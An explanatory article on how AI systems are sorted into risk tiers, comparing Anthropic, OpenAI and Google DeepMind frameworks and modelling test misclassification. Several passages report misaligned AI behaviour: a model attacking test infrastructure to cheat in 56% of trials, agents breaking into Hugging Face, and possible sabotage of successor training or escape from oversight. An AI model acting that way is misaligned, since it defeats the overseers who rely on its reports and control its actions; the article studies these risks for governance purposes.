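# Risk tiers for AI systems: how systems are classified, how the tiers are kept apart, and whether the separation holds

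## What it means to sort AI systems into risk tiers

A risk tier is a class of AI systems subject to the same safeguards or restrictions. Developers and governments use tiers because AI systems differ widely in the harm they could do. A program that only plays chess does not need the same rules as a model that can break into a power company's network. Anyone might be allowed to download a low-tier system, while a high-tier system might be restricted to guarded computers and a few vetted users. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Some block dangerous requests or monitor use, and others protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run.

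*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines tiers by expected harm and calls for developers to decide in advance how to respond to each tier. In its illustration, a society might accept a 1% chance of serious harm from a system but not a 5% chance, and an 85% chance of some insignificant harm but not a 95% chance. Caputo and colleagues concede that for many AI risks nobody can yet produce such figures without very large margins of error, so in practice most schemes rely on something easier to observe.

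### From laboratories to AI models

The best-known precedent comes from microbiology. Laboratories in the United States handle microbes at one of four biosafety levels, depending on how infectious the organism is, how severe a disease it causes, how easily it spreads and what work the laboratory does with it. Level 1 requires only an open bench and a sink. Level 2 adds limited access, warning signs and protective cabinets, and the upper levels add further protections. The standard manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, continues a series that CDC, the US public-health agency, began in 1984. It is advisory, and each laboratory has to assess its own risks. Organisms also have risk groups, which correlate with the biosafety levels but do not always match them, because a dangerous procedure can call for more protection than the microbe alone would.

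Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied this idea to AI in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023), which introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled loosely on biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, ASL-2 for the leading models of the day, and ASL-3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting on their own. At each level, Anthropic had to have containment measures in place to possess a model and deployment measures in place before anyone used it. Strictly speaking, an ASL is the set of safeguards, and "an ASL-3 model" is shorthand for a model whose abilities require the ASL-3 safeguards.

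In a text on the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic described the levels as "if-then" rules and credited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, with first suggesting such policies. The "if" is a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which a model moves into a higher tier. The "then" is the set of safeguards that must be ready before work continues.

Anthropic acknowledged from the start that the analogy to biosafety levels has a gap. Biosafety level 4 exists for pathogens that scientists already know, but ASL-4 was for systems that nobody had built, so the company put off defining it and promised to do so before training its first ASL-3 model. Developers also have to find out by experiment what a newly trained model can do, whereas a microbiologist usually knows which organism is in the flask.

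### What a tier can rest on

The oldest basis for sorting AI systems into risk tiers is intended use. The same model carries different risks when it drafts lesson plans than when it ranks job applicants, and several legal schemes treat the two uses differently for that reason. But intended use is largely what the seller declares it to be, and the seller of a general-purpose model cannot list everything that customers will do with it.

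Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is much easier to count, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations, so models below a fixed threshold can become more capable over time. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, recommend using compute as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that a very large training run can put a system in a higher tier, but a small one doesn't prove that the system is harmless.

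Measured capability is closer to the hazard. Testers give the model tasks in biology, chemistry or hacking and compare its performance with a threshold. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's best performance. A model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it. Anthropic therefore defined ASL-3 by what a model could do after further work costing less than 1% of its training cost, since a thief could remove its refusals for about that much. Caputo and colleagues point out that even a careful test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

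Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person's approval. Toh and Jain use a scale from 0 to 4:

- 0: the system only answers prompts.
- 1: it uses tools within a single turn, and a person confirms.
- 2: it carries out plans of several steps with human checkpoints.
- 3: it works for extended periods with delegated authority over outside actions.
- 4: it can acquire resources, start further agents or change its own deployment.

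A system's autonomy depends more on the product than on the model. The same model can be at autonomy level 0 in a chat window and level 3 in an agent that has a company's passwords.

### Keeping the tiers apart

A tier is of little use if people can reach a higher-tier system by the routes open to a lower one. Separation means keeping the higher-tier system away from users, networks or uses that only lower tiers allow. Much of the thinking about it is older than the ASLs. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compared a hosted AI model to a building with keycards, where the owner decides which rooms each visitor may enter. He distinguished use controls, which govern what people do with a system, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop people from altering or rebuilding the system to get around the use controls.

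Some use controls are built into the software. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they add blocking classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers and stop those in a forbidden area. Other controls restrict who can use the model. In Shevlane's example, a developer who does not want a language model used for diagnosis could remove medical text from its training data, or could leave the model unchanged and turn away customers who plan to diagnose patients. An access tier instead gives vetted users capabilities that the public does not receive. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for such a tier, with the example of cancer researchers who need biological capabilities that would be dangerous if they were generally available.

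Both kinds of control depend on the developer keeping hold of the weights. Shevlane shows why with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that tended to produce offensive text. Its makers published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users who found substitute code online could then use the model without restriction, while the rest could not use it. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot restore a safeguard that a user has removed or take the model back.

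Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of release: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. She noted that people who haven't been vetted can still gain access, because approved users can share a screen or a password, or send the files to a colleague. She still considered vetting a useful barrier, though developers can't fully monitor it.

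Isolation restricts the computers a model runs on rather than the customers who use it. Developers can run a model on machines cut off from the internet and from other systems, for example in a sandbox. Isolation matters most in internal deployment, when a company uses its own model before or without releasing it, because the public-facing controls may not apply there. Anthropic's first policy addressed two dangers relevant to isolation, an outsider stealing the weights and a model escaping on its own during internal use.

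The remaining method is to separate tiers in time. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-writing model it feared people would use for fake news and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released a version with 124 million parameters in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model after nine months. Between releases, OpenAI watched public forums and gave the larger versions to outside research partners. It found little evidence of misuse, though this monitoring would probably have missed misuse by a government. During the same months, a group of students built and published a similar model. A staged release can also end early. Solaiman records that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its makers first offered it as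 a hosted service.

### Errors in both directions

Under-classification puts a system in a lower tier than its hazard warrants. This leaves a dangerous system with weak safeguards, and the people harmed may have had no part in the decision. Over-classification puts a system in too high a tier and imposes unnecessary safeguards. Caputo and colleagues observe that safeguards are often expensive and stop people from using AI as they wish. They also warn that a company may avoid proper risk management when it hurts the company's market position, and that this pressure is strongest for the most capable systems. A developer that classifies its own models therefore has a constant incentive to under-classify them.

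The usual protection against under-classification is a safety buffer. Anthropic designed its 2023 tests to give a warning at roughly one sixth of the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) at which it expected real danger, and to be repeated at every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly missed the warning level at one test could grow to at most four times that level before the next, leaving a factor of only 1.5 for errors in the tests. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than testers had found, the company would stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for emergencies.

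Both errors appear in a scheme for agents that companies build for their own use. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts it in the top tier. According to their guide, a tool that only autocompletes code should fall in Tier 1, but their scoring puts it in Tier 2 because it stores session data and may see confidential code. Agents that make payments also come out in Tier 2, which looks too low, since the rubric reserves a 3 for the authority to execute transactions and the worked example gives these agents a 1. The scores are only illustrations, and Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation. They also discuss whether their rule is too strict, citing the NHS, Britain's health service, which adopted ambient voice technology despite its high-risk features and,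 they write, became much more efficient. They respond that strictness early on makes products more durable, but they give no data to support this.

### A complete scheme

Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model combines most of these elements. It has three tiers and covers who may obtain a system and on what terms.

| Tier | Purpose | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI for Learning | Education and AI literacy | Open to anyone, anonymously | Open |
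| 2: AI for Exploration | Research, development, experiment | Registration and identity checks, stricter as capability rises | Open or gated |
| 3: Full-Scale Frontier AI | Work with the highest capability and consequences | Vetted organisations, full logging, access revocable | Not public |

A system gets a provisional tier on each of four axes. The capability axis combines compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities, with the last carrying most weight at the border between Tiers 2 and 3. The autonomy axis uses the 0-to-4 scale. A third axis covers the consequences of failure in the field where the system works, and the fourth its declared use and its safety record. The final tier is the highest of the four:

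tier = max(capability tier, autonomy tier, domain tier, usage-and-safety tier)

Because a system's tier is set by its highest score on any axis, a vendor cannot bring a powerful agent down to Tier 1 by labelling it educational. Taking the maximum also prevents several harmless scores from offsetting a dangerous one, as they could in an average. However, an overestimate on a single axis can raise the whole system's tier, so the rule tends to over-classify systems.

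Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers instead of developers. They also propose a capability limit above which nobody should build or deploy a system, whatever the terms of access. The scheme has not been tried on real systems, and it does not set its own compute threshold or test score for separating Tier 2 from Tier 3. Toh and Jain accept that model weights will leak and that some developers will publish theirs regardless.

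### A coding agent in a hospital

Suppose a hospital's software team uses a coding agent to maintain the program that transfers lab results to patient records. An outside developer supplies the agent's language model. The agent reads the code, proposes edits and runs tests, and a programmer approves the changes at set checkpoints.

If the agent is classified by use, its tier depends on who describes that use. The developer sells a tool for writing software, which Toh and Jain would place in at least Tier 2. Their examples of high-consequence fields include aviation, defence and critical infrastructure but not medicine, so someone would have to decide whether a hospital's record system counts as critical infrastructure. The rubric of Liu and colleagues leaves less room for argument. If the agent can read patient data, it scores a 3 for data sensitivity, which alone puts it in Tier 3.

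Suppose the tiers are based on training compute, and the model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A regulator who set the Tier 3 threshold at the European figure would put the agent in that tier, while one who used the American figure would leave it in Tier 2. Under either threshold, a homework helper built on the same model would be in the same tier as the hospital agent, because the classification depends on training compute and not on where the system is used.

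If testers also find that the model gives no serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, its capabilities place it in Tier 2. But those tests measure how much the model helps an attacker, and they would not reveal that the agent sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms when it rewrites a dosage field.

If we classify the agent by autonomy, it also starts in Tier 2, at level 2 on Toh and Jain's scale. Some months later the team leaves the model's weights unchanged but lets the agent work overnight without approvals and connects it to the live record system. These changes raise it to level 3 and push it towards Tier 3. Liu and colleagues likewise expect coding agents with access to production systems to be in their top tier.

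The answers differ because one basis describes the setting, another the training run, another the test results, and another the permissions. The developer knows the compute and the test scores, while the hospital knows what data the agent handles and what it may do unsupervised. If the developer sets the tier only once, at release, the tier won't reflect what the hospital changes later. Caputo and colleagues therefore want classification repeated from before training until after release, including when new tools make an old model more capable or attackers find a new way around its safeguards.

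Two questions therefore apply to any scheme of tiers. Is the system in the right tier, and does it stay there?

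## The tiers AI developers have written for themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for sorting their own models into tiers. Each company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and can later amend its framework. The frameworks cover a short list of abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The hospital agent's dosage errors would not reach any of their thresholds.

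All three use if-then rules, and senior staff use the test results to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Some thresholds require stronger safeguards before the company releases the model, and others require them before it continues developing the model.

### RAND's security levels

Some of those safeguards protect the weights from theft. Developers often describe this protection on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out:

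- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyists who try the same attack on many targets.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attempts.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4: the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the few most capable states.

A company at SL4 could therefore still lose its weights if a major power made stealing them a priority. Moving up the scale involves more than better software. RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of controlled systems, cutting the number of people with access, and running a programme against insider threats.

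### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In October 2024, Anthropic divided each AI Safety Level (ASL) into a deployment standard, which covers use of the model, and a security standard, which covers theft of the model. A model could then need the ASL-3 security standard without needing the ASL-3 deployment standard.

In version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic described ASL-2 as a baseline. The ASL-2 deployment standard includes training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. The ASL-2 security standard should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 deployment safeguards have to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and ASL-3 security has to protect the weights against non-state attackers. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security requirement, so it isn't the same as RAND's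 SL3.

Version 2.2 sets out the tests in order:

1. Staff check whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. It is if it represents at least four times the effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation have accumulated.
2. If so, they test whether the model is unlikely to reach a capability threshold. One such threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
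3. If they cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold, Anthropic treats it as having crossed it and applies ASL-3.
4. They then assess whether the ASL-3 safeguards work, and whether the model might need ASL-4 instead.

In the third step, a model moves to the higher tier when the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic used this rule in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold.

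These rules replaced some of the numbers in the 2023 policy. The October 2024 version dropped the sixfold safety buffer and the fixed budget of 1% of training compute for elicitation. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy updates page that its tests in one domain were never designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence.

The same page gives the plan Anthropic published in 2024 for ASL-3. Access controls would adjust the safeguards to the user, with extra vetting for partners who needed looser ones. Blocking classifiers would work in real time, and slower monitoring would examine conversations afterwards. A rapid-response team would patch newly discovered jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's refusals. To protect the weights, Anthropic would require several people to authorise access and would plant fake weights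 to catch intruders. Anthropic described these plans as non-binding.

#### The version in force since July 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, citing the difficulty of acting alone while competitors continue. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, still uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for the safeguards on existing models, but it no longer prescribes controls for each future level. Instead, it describes four thresholds and, for each, what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry.

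| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: significant help for people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more dangerous |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: a substitute for scarce world-class expertise | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over more uses, plus advice to policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near SL4 |
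| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings: sabotage that could make a later catastrophe more likely | Report on capabilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research: full or dramatic acceleration of the work of top research teams | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests and stronger red-teaming | A strong argument covering state attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

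The threshold for novel weapons concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would have to replace a specialist the team would otherwise need to recruit, from a pool of perhaps a few hundred, and the weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic commits here to ASL-3 security, which is designed for non-state attackers, but advises the industry to meet the stronger SL4, which covers routine state operations.

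The sabotage threshold depends on the setting as well as the model. It applies to systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. Anthropic expects AI companies to be the first such setting, because a model there could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses this danger through eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low.

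Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

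Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so "double the rate" means an 81-fold scale-up in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because progress also depends on things like computing power. It also doesn't count if AI only keeps progress at its old pace while other sources of progress run out.

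Anthropic determined that it reached this threshold in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. A tier can therefore now depend on a forecast about the company as a whole, rather than on a test of one model against one threshold.

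METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already examined the question with access to a private version of Anthropic's August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That figure is relevant to only one of the policy's two baselines, because it does not compare current progress with the fastest earlier period.

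#### Who decides, and what happens without the safeguards

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide whether development and deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case rests largely on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

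Anthropic must get a full outside review of a report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits information important to judging the risk. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements but not confidential details.

The policy commits Anthropic to delaying a model that crosses the research threshold in two cases. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and Anthropic must then match or exceed their safeguards. If one competitor is close behind and careless, neither commitment applies. Anthropic would still "strongly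 consider" a pause, but the policy would not require one.

Some planned safeguards are public goals with deadlines. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one that the company completed in October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic built an automated system to find jailbreaks in its biological-weapons classifiers, aiming to match or exceed the combined findings of outside bounty hunters. It compared the two sets of results over about five months and judged for itself that it had met the target.

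### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if no mitigations are in place. The misuse levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A model would reach the manipulation level if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way likely to cause severe harm.

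DeepMind sets separate levels for research on AI itself. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. DeepMind takes a more tentative approach to models that might undermine human control. It checks whether a model can understand its own situation and get round basic oversight, and describes automated monitoring of the model's reasoning as an early safeguard.

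DeepMind sets the alert threshold in its early-warning evaluations below the critical level, which should leave time to respond before a later model reaches that level. If a model triggers an alert, staff assess it further and prepare a response. Before a general release of a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, a corporate governance body has to approve a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The 2025 version of the framework extended this review to large internal deployments of models at the advanced research levels.

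DeepMind uses the RAND scale more directly than Anthropic does. It recommends security in line with SL2 for the misuse levels, SL3 for research acceleration and SL4 for research automation. The recommendations are for the whole industry, because securing one company's weights achieves little if another company leaves an equivalent model exposed. SL2 is a lower standard than Anthropic's ASL-3 for comparable weapons capabilities, since ASL-3 is meant to stop non-state attackers more generally.

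### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two tiers, High and Critical. Under it, OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also requires sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

The second version, from April 2025, tracks three areas:

- In biology and chemistry, a High model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Critical model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention.
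- In cybersecurity, a High model removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target. The Critical level requires much more independent attacks on hardened systems.
- In AI self-improvement, a High model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. A Critical model is a superhuman research agent, or produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains this for several months.

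OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked areas in the 2025 version, though Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists harmful persuasion among them.

The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the test results and recommends a level and safeguards. Senior management makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. If a model reaches Critical before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls for that level, the 2025 text calls for the company to halt further development.

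OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The company said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by mid-November, but it has added to its procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to outside customers. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and runs frontier training without live internet access. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so its role is not entirely clear.

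### OpenAI's cyber ratings in 2026

OpenAI's cyber ratings moved from High to Critical in about seven months. They show how the framework operates when a capability is advancing quickly.

On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definite evidence that it met the description of that tier. The rating required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before release. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, used classifiers to detect misuse, and investigated suspicious activity. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity and improved its defences against jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request.

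OpenAI was still developing Astra when it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The framework has no third tier for "cannot rule out", but the conclusion had practical consequences because a Critical model requires safeguards during development. From that day, according to Constantin, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring system samples every token, the small units of text that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing cost.

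OpenAI was also responding to a separate incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the preliminary evidence on Astra as reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. The company paused some frontier training for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. Because OpenAI was responding to both, we can't tell how much of the slowdown the Astra finding alone would have caused.

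OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated the model Critical. Under the framework, either of two abilities is enough:

- It can find and develop working zero-day exploits, meaning attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal.

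Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. But OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra performed much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

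These results are strong evidence that Astra could produce zero-day exploits. It is harder to tell from OpenAI's post whether Astra met the threshold as worded. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems and "all severity levels", but the post describes expert-led attacks on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions Astra had met, though its summary closely follows the first.

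The Critical rating required protection against both people using Astra for attacks and Astra taking harmful actions without authorisation. To prevent attacks by users, OpenAI strengthened the model's refusals, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, which leaves 8.5% for the other safeguards to catch.

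To test for the second danger, OpenAI gave both models very difficult hacking tasks with tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that examine the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. The monitors covered both customer and internal use, and OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

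OpenAI concluded that these measures sufficiently minimised the risk. This was the company's own judgement, because the framework sets no required refusal rate or maximum number of harmful actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for vetted customers. Its predecessor had been rated High. The old tiers were evidently still in use during the rewrite.

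### What the frameworks share and where they are vague

| Framework | Tiers | Trigger | Required safeguards | Who signs off | If safeguards are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | ASLs for current safeguards; four capability thresholds | Tests and a wider judgement about risk or the pace of research | ASL-3 or stronger for weapons; reports, monitoring and security work for the other thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes board and trust | Delay is compulsory only past the research threshold and under certain conditions among competitors |
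| OpenAI, second version | High and Critical in three areas | Model fits the description of a level | High: before release. Critical: during development too | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; board committee oversees | No release at High; development halts at Critical until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, third version | Critical Capability Levels in each domain | Early-warning alert, followed by further assessment | Security from SL2 to SL4; safety case for deployment | Corporate governance body | No general release at a critical misuse level until the body approves the safety case |

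*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which METR updated in 2025, compares the published policies of twelve developers. Most include capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards for deployment, and conditions for halting deployment or development. Most also include regular model testing, with enough elicitation to avoid underestimating the models' capabilities, and some form of internal accountability. METR sets passages from the policies side by side rather than grading them, and the commitments under similar headings can differ widely.

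Cybersecurity, for example, has its own thresholds at OpenAI and DeepMind but not in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. In 2025 Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and might later need a threshold. A model with Astra's hacking skills would be in OpenAI's highest tier but would cross no cyber threshold at Anthropic, although those skills could still affect Anthropic's assessment of sabotage.

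The thresholds for automated research are just as hard to compare. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of AI progress, one of the two tests for OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold speed-up, and DeepMind's acceleration level refers to a "substantial" increase but gives no number. The same amount of progress in a year could put one company's models over its threshold but not another's.

The frameworks often describe safeguards by the result they should achieve. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" and OpenAI for a risk that is "sufficiently" minimised. This lets the companies change their methods as attackers adapt, whereas a fixed list of controls could soon become outdated. But it gives outsiders no definite standard for showing that a safeguard falls short. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment, and suggests that third parties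 should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. All three frameworks still leave that decision to the company that built the model.

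## The mathematics of thresholds and misclassification

A company deciding whether a model has reached a threshold relies mainly on test scores, which contain errors. Simple mathematics shows how those errors put models in the wrong tier and how much a safety buffer helps. The percentages in the worked examples are illustrations based on assumed values, not estimates of how often real tests fail.

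### How a test misses a dangerous model

Let c be a model's true capability in some area, such as helping with a biological weapon, and let T be the threshold. Testers do not see c. They see a score:

s = c − u + e

Here u is under-elicitation, the ability that testers fail to draw out, and e is random noise from sources such as the choice of questions. We assume that the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that the developer puts the model in the higher tier if s reaches T.

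If the model really lies a distance d above the threshold, then c = T + d. The test misses it when T + d − u + e is less than T, which happens when e is less than u − d. The chance of that is

P(miss) = Φ((u − d)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a point x standard deviations above the mean.

If a model is one standard deviation above the threshold (d = σ) and elicitation is perfect (u = 0), the test misses it 16% of the time. If under-elicitation is also one standard deviation (u = σ), it cancels the model's margin over the threshold, and the test misses the model 50% of the time.

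Asking four times as many independent questions halves the noise, σ, but leaves the under-elicitation, u, unchanged. When u is larger than d, the extra testing makes a miss more likely. If u = 2σ and d = σ, the chance of a miss is 84%, and halving the noise while u and d stay fixed raises it to 98%. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or keeping the best of several answers. It thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but repeating the same tests would not have revealed a shortfall.

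A developer can also miss a dangerous model because it has too few tests at the right level of difficulty. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, order tests by the severity of the danger they detect and estimate how dangerous a model is from the most severe danger it demonstrates. If the tests detect danger at a rate r per unit of severity, the chance that they detect none between the threshold and the model's true level is exp(−r × distance).

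In Bova and colleagues' example, severity runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With steady but fairly weak testing, evaluators have just under a 10% chance of never noticing that AI systems have crossed the threshold. This chance rises to 40% if they have few tests for dangers above 6, and to more than 80% if the threshold lies beyond the well-tested range. Bova and colleagues also chose their numbers for illustration. They assume that tests never raise false alarms, so their results cover only under-classification.

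One proposal is to divide a testing budget between dangers at the level of current models and the more severe dangers ahead. Evaluators who test only near the current level accumulate errors in their estimates, while those who test only at the threshold cannot detect models approaching it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it.

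### What a safety buffer gains and costs

A developer with a safety buffer of size k restricts a model once its score reaches T − k. The chance of a miss becomes

P(miss) = Φ((u − d − k)/σ)

With u and d both equal to σ, a buffer of 2σ cuts it from 50% to 2.3%. The price is more false alarms. For a harmless model that lies a distance g below the threshold,

P(false alarm) = Φ((k − u − g)/σ)

If g = 2σ and the other values stay the same, the chance of a false alarm is 16%. Without the buffer it would be 0.1%.

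| Under-elicitation | Buffer | Chance of missing a model σ above the threshold | Chance of restricting a model 2σ below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% | 2.3% |
| σ | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| σ | σ | 16% | 2.3% |
| σ | 2σ | 2.3% | 16% |
| 0 | 2σ | 0.1% | 50% |

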